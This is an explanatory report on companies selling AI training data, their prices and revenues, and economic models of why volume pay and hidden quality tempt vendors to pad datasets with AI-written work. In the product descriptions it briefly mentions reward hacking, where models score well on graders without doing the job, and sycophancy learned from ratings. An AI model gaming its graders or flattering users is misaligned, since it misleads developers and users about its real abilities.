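# Can startups that sell AI training data keep up its quality? Market incentives, AI-generated datasets and their effect on models

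## What data vendors sell, to whom and at what price

Data vendors make or collect training data and sell it to the developers of AI models. Their main customers are the few companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their products range from labels on photographs to simulated offices in which a model practises clerical work. *Feeding the machine*, a feature in The Verge from late 2025, put spending on their products that year above $10 billion, based on rough estimates from investors and people in the industry, with nearly all of it coming from about five buyers. It is hard to say whether vendors can keep up the quality of their data, because buyers often cannot judge a dataset's quality until they have paid for it and trained on it, and because an AI model can now write something that looks like expert work for a tiny part of an expert's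 fee.

Language models are first pre-trained on enormous quantities of text and code, much of it from the internet, from which they learn language and general knowledge. In post-training, developers then use worked examples, feedback and practice to get the model to answer a question or finish a job instead of merely continuing a text. Vendors now sell mostly for post-training, because much of the material it needs was never published. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the trade, points out that a lawyer revising a contract makes many choices that never reach a web page. Somebody has to find people who have done such work and get them to write down how they did it.

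### The products

The oldest product is labels, such as a box that a worker draws round a stop sign in a photograph or a tag that marks a Reddit comment as angry or amused. Preference ratings came with chatbots. A worker reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict such choices and uses its predictions to reward the chatbot during training, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ratings have limits. Models learn tricks from them, such as telling users that they have made an excellent point, and rating medical advice takes medical training.

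So developers turned to experts, who write sample answers and, increasingly, rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. *Feeding the machine* gives an example from a medical test published by OpenAI, in which a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour. The model earns points for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and start CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. The whole test has nearly 50,000 criteria. People who write rubrics told The Verge that it is not unusual to spend ten hours or more on one, and people in the industry said that developers order tens or hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run.

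A training environment is a simulated workplace for a model, with files, programs and buttons. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at startups and AI developers for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, distinguish the environment from its tasks. A task is an instruction together with a grader, which is the test, program or model that scores the attempt. In a copy of Excel, for instance, the task might be to build a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, the grader scores each one, and the training software adjusts the model towards whatever earned high scores. A copy of Excel can hold hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one. Good graders are hard to make because models learn to score well without doing the job (reward hacking).

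Much of the newer business is in environments for office work. Mercor, a vendor that started as a hiring platform, bought the startup Deeptune in July 2026. Mercor's experts write the tasks and rubrics, and Deeptune builds the imitation apps in which the model does the tasks, according to Lazarus (2026), *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*. Handshake, a campus recruiting site that now also sells training data, looks for people such as petroleum engineers and rebuilds their files, software and tools, according to 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026). The Paris startup Ooak, covered in Shao's *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (December 2026), licenses the records of real companies and builds simulated offices. Some vendors seek records from bankrupt companies. The Chinese firm Humanlaya buys their emails and business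 records, and wants companies that had about 100 staff at their peak.

The last product is text written by an AI model, such as question-and-answer pairs, fictional records, or reasoning traces, which are the steps a model wrote out to reach an answer. For example, if a model solves a mathematics problem and a checker confirms the result, developers can train another model to imitate the worked solution. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Environments also produce this kind of data, because developers save a model's successful attempts and reuse them as training examples.

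### How much of the work an AI model does

AI-generated data, also called synthetic data, can be sold without deception. Gretel, a San Francisco startup that the chipmaker Nvidia bought in 2025, openly sold tools for making it, so customers knew the data was synthetic, though it could still be bad. *Companies crave fresh data to train AI models* (Goldman, 2024) describes a bank that wants data resembling its customer records but containing no real customers. The bank types a request, and Gretel's system produces millions of fictional names, dates and account balances. Ali Golshan, Gretel's chief executive, told Goldman that quality depends on starting from a seed of real data, which limits what the system makes up.

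Most expert data now seems to be human work done with AI help. Alex Ratner runs Snorkel AI, a vendor that began with labelling software. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, all the data leading developers use will involve people and will also need synthetic and automated methods, according to an interview relayed in 張 (2026), *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元*. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on paying its own employees, according to a funding announcement by its chief executive, Foody (2026), *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. That ratio leaves out the contractors who write the data, and Foody does not break down what the models do. "AI help" can mean that a doctor has a model tidy a rubric's grammar, or that a doctor glances at a rubric written by a model and approves it.

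A vendor that sells AI output as human work misinforms the buyer, even if the text is no different from data sold openly as synthetic. 硅星人Pro relays reports from unnamed sources that experts lend their names to synthetic data. These reports are weak evidence by themselves, but buyers do worry about the problem. A researcher at a young AI company asked Barber and Denain about contractors, "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?" The vendor may also be deceived, since a contractor can paste in a chatbot's answer without telling anyone.

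### From developer to worker

An order starts when a developer finds something its model does badly. The vendor turns the request into instructions, recruits people, checks their work and delivers the result. Often another firm stands between the vendor and the workers. In early 2024 Scale AI, then the best-known vendor, went to Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, so their work passed through two companies before it reached a developer. When the engineers complained of missing pay, Mercor's founders decided to sell to developers directly. In China an order may pass through several subcontractors. Surge AI, one of the largest vendors, hires its gig workers through a subsidiary, Data Annotation, whose website does not mention Surge, according to the investment researchers at Contrary Research.

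Data vendors can pay workers by the hour or by the label while charging AI developers by the project or for finished data. Data Annotation advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work in August 2026, and $75 to $150 for engineers, lawyers, doctors and finance specialists. Simple labels have long earned workers pennies apiece. Surge charges developers a fee per project, and Snorkel sells finished data products instead of hours. According to 硅星人Pro, buyers in China usually pay an agreed sum for a task or project, and the vendor pays its experts out of that sum. When an expert finishes a task an hour sooner, the vendor, the worker or both can therefore benefit financially, depending on how each is paid.

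Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times. That is roughly $130 each, which suggests that many of them work at most a few hours a day.

### Revenues and prices

Mercor is probably the largest of these vendors by revenue. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports its sales and its latest funding round. The figures for the four vendors below do not all measure the same thing.

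| Vendor | Revenue | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | over $2 billion | annualized, June 2026 | Riley |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | the year 2024; Surge has published nothing newer | Contrary Research |
| Handshake, AI business only | about $1 billion | yearly revenue before it pays experts, 2026 | 虎嗅网 |
| Snorkel AI | over $350 million | annualized, September 2026 | 張 |

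"Annualized" revenue is one month's revenue times twelve, so for a fast-growing firm it is higher than actual revenue over the past year. Mercor's actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarized in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors. Handshake likewise pays 60 to 70% to its experts and keeps about $300 million. These margins are thin by software-company standards, which makes labour the obvious cost to cut. Investors are still optimistic. Mercor's November funding round valued it at $20 billion, and Snorkel AI (2026) announced a valuation of $3.5 billion in September.

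The vendors also depend on very few customers. Developers of AI models supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in that half-year. Contrary Research lists the ease of switching vendors among the risks to Surge, because most of its customers also have contracts with its rivals. A developer that notices problems with a delivery can place its next order with another vendor.

Prices for single items are harder to find, and the best figures come from Barber and Denain. Their interviewees mostly put a reinforcement learning task at $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare for complex software engineering. The simulated workplace costs extra, at about $20,000 for a copy of a website and around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. 硅星人Pro found similar prices in China, with 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440)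 for a record of how a user carried out a task and about 10,000 yuan for a work scenario with every step included.

Expert time explains much of this. At the specialist rates Data Annotation advertises, ten hours of work on a rubric cost $750 to $1,500, not counting review. Surge charges 1.5 to 10 times as much as its competitors, and it pitches to the researchers who will use the data, hoping they can see the difference in quality.

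Buyers can also pay for exclusive access. Two founders of environment startups independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones. At that rate, a vendor must sell the same tasks to four or five buyers to earn as much as it would from one exclusive sale. Selling to several buyers spreads the cost of experts and checking, but every buyer gets the same mistakes.

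Developers often spend more on training with a task than on buying it. Mechanize, a startup that sells environments, estimates that they spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. That is twelve times the price of a $200 task and more than the price of a $2,000 one. A worthless $500 task could therefore waste $2,900. Mechanize benefits from a high estimate, which makes expensive tasks look like good value, and the true figure must vary a lot with the length of the task and the size of the model. Still, it seems right that a developer that saves a few hundred dollars by buying a bad task may lose more than that by training on it.

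### What quality means

Vendors all advertise quality, and the word covers four things that can come apart.

Correctness is the plainest of them. The label fits the photograph, the expert's answer is right, and the grader gives a high score only to work that deserves it. Google's GoEmotions dataset, which sorts Reddit comments by emotion, shows how correctness fails at the simple end. Surge relabelled it in 2022 and judged 30% of the labels severely wrong; a sarcastic comment about cold McDonald's food had gone down as love. (Surge sells labels, so it was marking a competitor's work.)

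Variety is a property of the delivery as a whole. A thousand near-copies of one expense claim can all be correct, but they add little after the first few. Buyers can also make near-copies themselves. 硅星人Pro describes developers that buy 100,000 items and rework them into 300,000, so the vendor has to offer items from a different branch of law to get another order.

A task's difficulty has to suit the model being trained. Common methods of reinforcement learning compare several attempts at the same task and favour the better ones, so the model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Several of the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model succeeds 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%, in 64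 attempts and about 92% in 128. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it around 70% of the time. A well-made task can therefore become useless within months as the model improves.

Data has truthful provenance if there is an accurate record of where it came from, who or what made it, and any changes to it. This is separate from whether the data is correct. If a chatbot wrote a contract review and a lawyer only signed it, every line may be sound, but the buyer has still paid a lawyer's rate and may unknowingly be training on the output of a competitor's model.

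## Economic theory: why volume pay and hidden quality lower standards

A vendor saves most of a lawyer's fee by having a chatbot write a contract review that the lawyer only signs. Whether this is worth the risk depends on how often buyers check the work, what they can recognize, and how much future business the vendor could lose. Economists worked out most of the relevant theory decades ago for used cars, piece workers and home builders, and it applies fairly well to training data. It can show the direction and rough strength of the incentives, but not how many vendors lower their quality in response. Numbers in the worked examples are illustrative unless a source is given.

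### The penalty that deters padding

Suppose a developer pays $50 for each item of expert data, whatever its quality (volume pay). A careful item costs the vendor $30 to make. A padded item, which an AI model writes and nobody reads, costs $1. The vendor saves $29 each time it delivers a padded item instead of a careful one. In general, the saving is c − s, where c is the cost of careful work and s is the cost of the AI-generated substitute.

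The developer spot-checks a share a of the items, and an inspector who looks at a padded item recognizes it with probability d. The chance of catching any one padded item is therefore a × d. If the vendor must pay a penalty F for each padded item that the developer catches, padding costs it a × d × F per item on average. Honesty pays when

F ≥ (c − s) / (a × d)

Suppose the developer checks 4% of items and its inspectors recognize half of the padded ones. The chance of catching a padded item is then 0.04 × 0.5, or 2%, so the penalty has to be at least 29 / 0.02 = $1,450, which is 29 times the item's $50 price. Refusing to pay for bad items is not enough, because the vendor would lose an average of $1 per padded item while saving $29. For refusal alone to work, the developer would have to catch 58% of padded items, which it could not do even by checking every item, because its inspectors recognize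 only half of the padded ones.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, and later economists have analysed crime in this way. A would-be offender compares the gain with the size of the penalty and the chance of receiving it. The comparison leaves out conscience, and firms sometimes behave better than it predicts. In the United States in the late 1970s and early 1980s, firms generally followed environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines were low.

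Even before chatbots, a hurried worker could pad a dataset by dashing off items for, say, $15 each. Deterring that would take a penalty of $750 in the same example. AI text, at $1 an item, roughly doubles the necessary penalty. Further drops in cost would matter little, since reducing s from $1 to nothing adds only $50. Worse detection could raise the penalty much more. If AI writing improves until inspectors recognize one padded item in ten instead of one in two, the necessary penalty rises to $7,250.

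A developer could create a large penalty by rejecting a whole delivery over one bad item, but careful experts make mistakes too. If 1% of an honest vendor's items contain a mistake, and inspectors spot these at the same rates, the developer would reject a delivery of 1,000 items about 18% of the time. Honest vendors would want a higher price to cover that risk.

The same condition applies between the vendor and its own contractors, but Mercor's contractors earn roughly $130 a day on average, and few of them could afford a $1,450 penalty for a bad rubric. Economists call the general problem moral hazard. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a study of how to pay people who rate AI answers, defines it for this kind of work as annotators supplying low-quality annotations "without bearing the full consequences of doing so". Unlike the annotator, the company does not know how carefully the work was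 done.

### Paying for what a buyer can count

Some workers pad their output, but more often they do the job with less attention than it needs, and the buyer sees only how many items arrived. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs like this, where an employer can measure only some parts of the work. One example is teaching. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers have a reason to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Another is a production worker on piece rates, who makes more items of lower quality.

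In their model the worker divides effort between volume, which the employer counts, and care, which the employer cannot observe. For a worker who does not mind risk, and who would take some care even without a bonus, the best payment per extra item is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the buyer of one more item, and B₂ is the value of a little more care. The C terms describe how quickly effort becomes a burden, and their ratio gives the amount of care the worker drops to make one more item. Suppose an extra item is worth $50 to the buyer, but the worker drops $40 worth of care to make it. The buyer should then pay only $10 for each extra item and provide the rest of the worker's pay as a fixed sum. If the lost care is worth $50 or more, the buyer should pay nothing for volume.

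Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best contract can be a flat fee with no bonus, even when part of the work is easy to measure. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes a renovation on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. The builder cares only about total effort, not how it is divided, so any bonus for speed draws all of that effort into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that piece rates in manufacturing are fairly rare and often come with careful monitoring of quality.

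The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. That may be true of a doctor who enjoys writing rubrics, but it seems a less safe assumption for someone with easy access to a chatbot who works from home for a company they know only through a website. Hourly pay, which Data Annotation offers, removes the reward for rushing. But a contractor can still have the chatbot write the item and bill for the hours, so the vendor still has to check the work.

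Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that firms will hire employees rather than outside contractors where performance is hard to measure. They cite evidence from American electronics companies, where difficulty in measuring individual salespeople's results was the best predictor of an in-house sales force. The data trade may be moving in the same direction, since a founder told Barber and Denain of "substantially more in-housing" as AI developers build their own data teams. But the reasons Barber and Denain list are vendors' profit margins, secrecy about what a model is training on, and the developers' own expertise in fields like AI research. None of these is about measuring quality, so the trend is consistent with the prediction but only weak evidence for it.

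### How bad data can drive out good

Hidden quality also affects honest vendors, because buyers cannot tell them from dishonest ones. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates the problem using the example of used cars. The seller knows whether a car is a lemon (a bad one) but the buyer does not, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, which leaves a larger share of lemons on the market.

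In Akerlof's main example, hidden quality stops trade entirely. Car quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values the same car at 1.5x, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price p up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, and a buyer values the average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. This is true whatever the price, so nobody trades.

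This problem is worse for data. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, class data as an experience good, meaning that buyers learn its quality only by using it. A mechanic can inspect a used car before the buyer pays for it, but a developer that has examined every item in a dataset already has most of what it was going to pay for. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that also compares bad data to lemons, describes the tension between letting buyers value data and giving too much of that value away. Vendors can show a sample, but because they choose it, it may be better than the rest of the dataset.

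Some theory of data markets leaves this problem out. *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024) studies which menu of datasets and prices earns a seller the most when buyers can combine a purchase with their own data. Under certain conditions, the best menu is a single price for the most informative dataset. The model assumes that the seller commits to the menu in advance and that the buyer receives exactly the dataset it describes. It also assumes that the seller can produce any dataset at no cost, and so has nothing to gain by skimping on quality. The result is therefore useful for pricing data that matches its description, but it doesn't show whether sellers will supply such data.

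To see how lemons could affect training environments, suppose a good task costs a vendor $1,000 to make and is worth $4,000 to a developer after computing costs. A bad task teaches the model nothing and wastes $2,400 of computing. The environment vendor Mechanize estimated the $2,400 in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). It expects an attempt at a task to produce about 500,000 tokens (word fragments) before long. At a list price of $15 per million tokens, the 64 attempts in a training run cost $480, and Mechanize assumes that a developer uses each task in five runs.

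If a share q of the tasks on sale is good, a task of unknown quality is worth

4,000q − 2,400(1 − q) = 6,400q − 2,400

to the developer. This covers the honest vendor's $1,000 only if q is at least 3,400/6,400, or about 53%. At 60% good, the developer will pay up to $1,440 and careful vendors can make a living. At 50% it will pay no more than $800. Careful vendors then lose at least $200 on every task, and as they leave, the share of good tasks falls further. Below 37.5% the developer should turn down even free tasks, because the average task costs more in wasted computing than it brings in.

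The threshold depends heavily on the cost of computing. Erdil and colleagues use the list price because a company could sell the same computing to customers for that much. If the true cost is a third of that, or $800, and nothing else about the task changes, the threshold drops from 53% to 28%. As computing per task grows, a market can tolerate fewer bad tasks.

Erdil and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same costs. Because a bad task wastes so much computing, they expected developers to move towards expensive, carefully made tasks and to spend a few thousand dollars on each within about a year. Expensive computing does give developers a reason to pay more for good tasks, but it doesn't help them tell which tasks are good, and higher prices also attract sellers of bad ones.

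The market for training data has not collapsed, so buyers must either be able to judge quality somewhat or trust some sellers. Akerlof lists several institutions that help, including guarantees, licences and degrees, and brand names. A vendor that replaces a bad task under guarantee rarely refunds the buyer's computing costs. Vendors also advertise their experts' qualifications heavily, but a medical degree shows only that a doctor could write a good rubric, not that the doctor wrote the one being sold. Brand names may help more, because disappointed customers can stop buying.

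### When a reputation is worth protecting

Suppose a vendor earns the same profit every quarter as long as it delivers good data. In any quarter it could pad the delivery and gain an extra three quarters' profit, but the developer would notice and never order again. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar of next quarter's profit. It is below one because of interest and because next quarter's order may never come. The future profit at risk is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ), quarters' profit today. Padding is no more profitable than delivering good data if this is at least 3, so δ must be at least 0.75. If the developer notices padding only half the time, δ must be at least 0.86.

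The vendor also needs to earn a profit worth protecting, as Klein and Leffler (1981) showed in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. In their model, customers tell one another about all cheating at no cost, but reputation still fails to maintain quality when competition pushes the price down to the cost of good work. An honest firm then earns nothing extra, so it loses nothing by giving up future sales. To get good work, customers have to pay a premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money".

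For example, the vendor that spends $30 on a careful item and $1 on a padded one saves $29 an item by padding an entire delivery, whatever price it charges. But the profit it puts at risk depends on that price.

| Price per item | Honest profit per item | Extra gain from padding, in periods of honest profit | Lowest δ at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $20 | 1.45 | 0.59 |
| $40 | $10 | 2.9 | 0.74 |
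| $30 | $0 | no limit | none |

A developer that bargains hard over price may therefore get worse data, even from a vendor whose costs have not changed. Surge's high prices look like the kind of premium Klein and Leffler described, but they could also reflect higher costs or good salesmanship. A premium also gives a vendor a reason to be honest only if customers leave when quality drops.

High profits should attract new firms that compete them away. Klein and Leffler argue that firms compete by spending the price premium on things that would become worthless if they lost their customers' trust, such as a logo or an expensive shopfront. The risk of losing these investments gives firms a reason to maintain quality. A data vendor's equivalents might be a recruiting network or checking software built for one customer's needs, although a recruiting network is a weaker safeguard because it has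 other uses.

Data vendors arguably have short horizons. A dataset is valuable because it teaches models a skill they lack. Once models have the skill, they can cheaply produce any number of examples themselves, and the dataset should lose nearly all its value. This has already happened to simple annotation. In 2023 researchers began to find that language models beat crowdworkers at various text-labelling tasks, and much of the money has since moved to software engineers and people with doctorates. Simulated websites could lose their value too. The obvious ones already exist, unemployed programmers and coding models can both build more, and open-source projects give environments away. A founder who expects a product to be worthless in a year has little to gain from a reputation for making it well.

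If demand for a vendor's speciality has a one-in-four chance of ending each quarter, it lasts four quarters on average. With interest at 3% a quarter, δ is 0.75/1.03, or 0.73, and a vendor who can gain three quarters' profit by padding earns more by doing so. If demand lasts two years on average, δ is 0.85 and staying honest is more profitable. According to Klein and Leffler, a known end date is worse than an uncertain one. In the last period a seller has no future sales to lose, so it cheats, and customers who foresee this will pay only for minimum quality. The seller then has no reason to protect its reputation in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

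But a vendor can outlast its datasets. Mercor and Surge sell access to people and a system for checking their work, and a developer that was happy with last year's legal rubrics may well order this year's engineering tasks from the same firm. The buyers are also few and large, so losing one does a vendor serious harm. Growth helps too, because it puts more of the profit in the future. If the vendor's profit grows by 10% a quarter, the lowest discount factor in the first example falls from 0.75 to 0.68. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only thing limiting the company's revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks at the quality customers required, which would give the company little reason to cut corners.

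The incentive to keep up quality seems to depend on the seller. A large vendor with many products and steady customers has a lot to lose from selling bad data. A startup with one product, whose founders would be content with a couple of big sales, has much less to lose, and a contractor on a three-week project may have almost nothing. Since vendors rely on contractors, even an honest vendor has to watch for people with much shorter time horizons than its own.

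The prospect of repeat orders also gives a seller reason to maintain quality only if the buyer can trace failures to that seller. A developer may train a model on data from several vendors, and if the model disappoints, it may be unclear whose data was at fault. Bad products do reach the market. A researcher at one AI developer complained to Barber and Denain about the many buggy, useless copies of websites on offer.

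Buyers who order only once cannot punish poor quality by withholding their next order, so they depend on hearing about other buyers' experiences. *Designing Reputation Systems for Manufacturing Data Trading Markets* (Yamamoto and Hayashi, 2025) simulated a market with 2,000 sellers and 2,000 buyers of factory data, in which both sides learned by trial and error which strategies worked. It compared five established ways of calculating a seller's reputation, and one called PeerTrust matched prices to quality most closely. How a market records complaints can therefore matter, as well as whether it records them. The simulated buyers are somewhat artificial, because Yamamoto and Hayashi estimated their preferences from users' activity on Kaggle, a data-science competition site, and counted a vote for a dataset as a purchase. Leading AI developers also like to keep their training priorities secret,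 so they may not want to rate their suppliers in public.

### Harm to people outside the sale

Unlabelled AI-generated data can also hurt developers who never dealt with the seller. Datasets get resold, copied and published, and text from models trained on them ends up on the internet. Another developer may then collect this material believing that people wrote it. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and pollution is the standard example. Each seller adds only a little of this material and pays for none of the damage, so it has too little reason to label its data, even if its own customer is satisfied.

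*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) models poor content as a form of pollution. AI can replace human labour in making poor content but only assists it in making good content. Poor content therefore becomes far cheaper while good content stays expensive, and producers make too much of the poor kind. The model covers a monopoly platform and its audience, so it applies to data vendors only by analogy. Much of what vendors sell also stays inside the company that bought it, particularly under exclusive contracts, so vendors probably add much less to the shared pool of data than people who post AI-written text directly to the web.

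*The Economics of Model Collapse* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov, 2026) proposes a formula for the best subsidy for human-made data, but the formula looks wrong. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on earlier models' outputs. The paper measures how far generated data has drifted from human data with a standard statistic, KL, and multiplies it by a weight κ to get the cost to society. It gives the best subsidy as KL/(2κ), so for a given amount of drift, the subsidy per unit halves if collapse becomes twice as costly. One would expect the subsidy to rise instead, and the paper's intermediate steps also point that way. The formula would make sense if κ measured the cost of paying the subsidy, since a subsidy s with benefit KL × s and cost κs² is best at KL/(2κ). The derivation may mix up the two costs, but this is hard to confirm because the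 paper gives only proof sketches and refers readers to an appendix for the rest. Without an explanation, the formula is no guide to how much to pay for human data. The argument for labelling AI-generated data does not depend on the formula, since it follows from the externality alone.

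## Theory and simulation: payment rules that reward honest data

Paying by volume rewards padding because a bad item earns the seller as much as a good one. Economists and computer scientists have designed payment rules under which sellers should earn the most by delivering real data and describing it accurately. Some rely on free samples or tests of the delivered data, while others compare sellers with one another or measure how much each dataset improves a model. Several have proofs that honesty pays, but the proofs depend on assumptions that a seller using a chatbot may be able to violate.

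### Free samples

Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan (2026), in *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples*, model a buyer who wants to estimate one number, such as how often doctors approve of a chatbot's answers. Each item for sale is a measurement of that number, with little noise if the seller is good and a lot if the seller is bad. Sellers decide how many free items to offer before they know how good their data will be for a particular buyer. The buyer then updates its beliefs about each seller based on how widely the free items are scattered.

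Next, the sellers quote their costs, and the buyer gives the whole order to the seller with the lowest value of

σ² × ψ

Here σ² is the variance (the usual measure of noise) that the buyer expects from that seller. The virtual cost ψ is the seller's cost per item plus an allowance for profit, which the buyer has to leave so that sellers don't overstate their costs. If costs range evenly from $0.50 to $2, a seller with a cost of $1 has a virtual cost of $1.50. The size of the order is

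n* = σ / √(λψ)

where σ is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) and λ is higher for buyers who care more about saving money than about accuracy. If the buyer expects half the standard deviation, it orders half as many items, because it needs fewer measurements when each one is more accurate.

As a result, a seller can lose business by proving that its data is good. In the paper's simulations, λ is 0.007, 60% of sellers are good, and a bad seller's data has a standard deviation of 50. Suppose a good seller's data has a standard deviation of 5. Without samples, the buyer expects a variance of 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 2,500 = 1,015, or a standard deviation of about 32, and would order 310 items from a seller with a virtual cost of $1.50. If samples convince the buyer that the seller is good, the order shrinks to 48.

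If all sellers have the same costs and samples reveal quality perfectly, sellers offer samples only when they face enough rivals. With two sellers and no samples, each sells 155 items on average. A seller who offers samples when its rival doesn't will sell 48 items if it turns out to be good and none if it turns out to be bad, or about 29 on average, so neither seller offers them. With 20 sellers and no samples, each sells only 15.5 items on average, so offering samples is better. Once the other 19 offer samples too, a seller who refuses has almost no chance of making a sale, because at least one rival will nearly always look good. In the full model, costs differ and competition also reduces the profit per item for sellers who don't offer samples, so samples become worthwhile with fewer rivals.

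Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, for any number of sellers, the gap between good and bad data can be so large that nobody offers samples. They also prove that, for any fixed gap, enough competition leads every seller to offer as many samples as the rules allow. They simulated markets of two to ten sellers, each of whom could offer up to five free items. With ten sellers, the only stable outcome they found in which all sellers did the same thing was for each to offer all five. With fewer sellers and a large gap, sellers sometimes offered two items or none.

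The risk of a smaller order probably matters less for training data, because the developer isn't estimating a single number. If it likes a vendor's legal rubrics, it may well order more of them. The vendor still has the other reason to withhold samples, which is that they may turn out badly.

A bigger problem is that the model requires free samples to be drawn at random from the data the buyer will receive, whereas a real vendor can choose what to show. A vendor with only 100 good items in 1,000 can still show 20 good ones. If the dataset already exists, the buyer can solve this by choosing the sample items itself. But developers often order custom data, and a vendor can have its best experts write the sample and give the main job to cheaper workers, so the buyer would also have to check the delivered data.

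### Checks after delivery

Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026), in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, design an auction in which the buyer tests the winner's data before paying. Each seller states a price per item, p, and the variance of its data, V. The buyer multiplies them to get a score, p × V, which is the price of a fixed amount of information. The lowest score wins, but the second-lowest score, S, determines the payment, so that sellers gain nothing by inflating their prices. The winner receives S/V per item and must deliver

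n = √β × V / √S

items, where β is higher for buyers who care more about accuracy.

Suppose seller A's items cost $2 each to make and have a variance of 8, so its honest score is 16. Its closest rival's score is 25, and β is 10,000. Seller A has to deliver 160 items at $3.125 each. It receives $500, spends $320 and makes a profit of $180.

The total payment is √(βS), or $500, whatever variance A claims. If A claims a variance of 4 instead of 8, it gets the same $500 for only 80 items, and its profit rises to $340. Without a test, a seller profits most by understating its variance as much as it can.

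The test estimates the variance from the delivered data. If the estimate is higher than the seller claimed, the buyer pays nothing and the seller bears the cost of making the data. Hu and colleagues compare a strict test, which uses the estimate as it stands, with a lenient one that allows for error, so that honest sellers fail only about 5% of the time. The table gives A's approximate average profit for four possible claims, assuming the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

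| Claimed variance | Items owed | Profit, no test | Profit, strict test | Profit, lenient test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | $340 | −$160 | −$150 |
| 6 | 120 | $260 | −$230 | −$40 |
| 8 (the truth) | 160 | $180 | −$50 | $170 |
| 10 | 200 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The strict test is too harsh because an honest seller fails it about half the time through bad luck. A is therefore better off understating its quality and delivering 25% more data than it should need to. Some honest sellers would stay out of the auction. Under the lenient test, the true claim is the most profitable of the four.

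Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For large orders, a seller does almost as well as it can by claiming slightly lower quality than the truth and adding a small markup to its price. The lower claim makes it less likely to fail the test through bad luck, and the markup compensates it for the remaining risk. Exaggerating a little would gain the seller very little, and exaggerating a lot would almost certainly make it fail. In well-behaved cases, the understatement and the markup shrink roughly in line with √(log n / n), where n is the number of items in the order, so both are about a seventh as large for 10,000 items as for 100.

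They also simulated the auction with CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that many people have labelled. The buyer wanted to know how often an image classifier agrees with a randomly chosen person. The ten sellers differed in how many independent labels they supplied for each photograph. A seller could overstate this number by, for example, reusing labels or hiring raters who tend to make the same mistakes. Without a test, sellers profited most by exaggerating their quality as much as possible. With the lenient test, they profited most by understating it very slightly, and with the strict test, by understating it much more.

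As with spot checks, refusing to pay is a weak deterrent when fakes cost almost nothing to make. Seller A would earn $500 whenever its fakes passed the test, so faking would be more profitable than honest work if the fakes passed more than about a third of the time. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that every item costs at least some fixed minimum. It also treats each seller's quality as fixed, whereas a real vendor can choose how much care to take.

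The test might not catch fake data anyway, because both this auction and the free-sample model treat high variance as a sign of low quality and assume that the items are right on average. A chatbot that approves every medical answer produces data with no variance, so it would rank highest among sellers. The buyer could notice that its approvals are wrong only by comparing them with something else.

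### Comparing sellers with one another

If several sellers are sampling the same thing, honest datasets should resemble one another. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, build a payment rule on this idea. They start from a standard statistic for comparing two datasets, X with n items and Y with m items:

CvM = nm/(n + m)² × Σ (F_X(z) − F_Y(z))²

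F_X(z) is the share of items in X that are no larger than z, and the sum runs over every item in both datasets. A low result means the datasets look alike.

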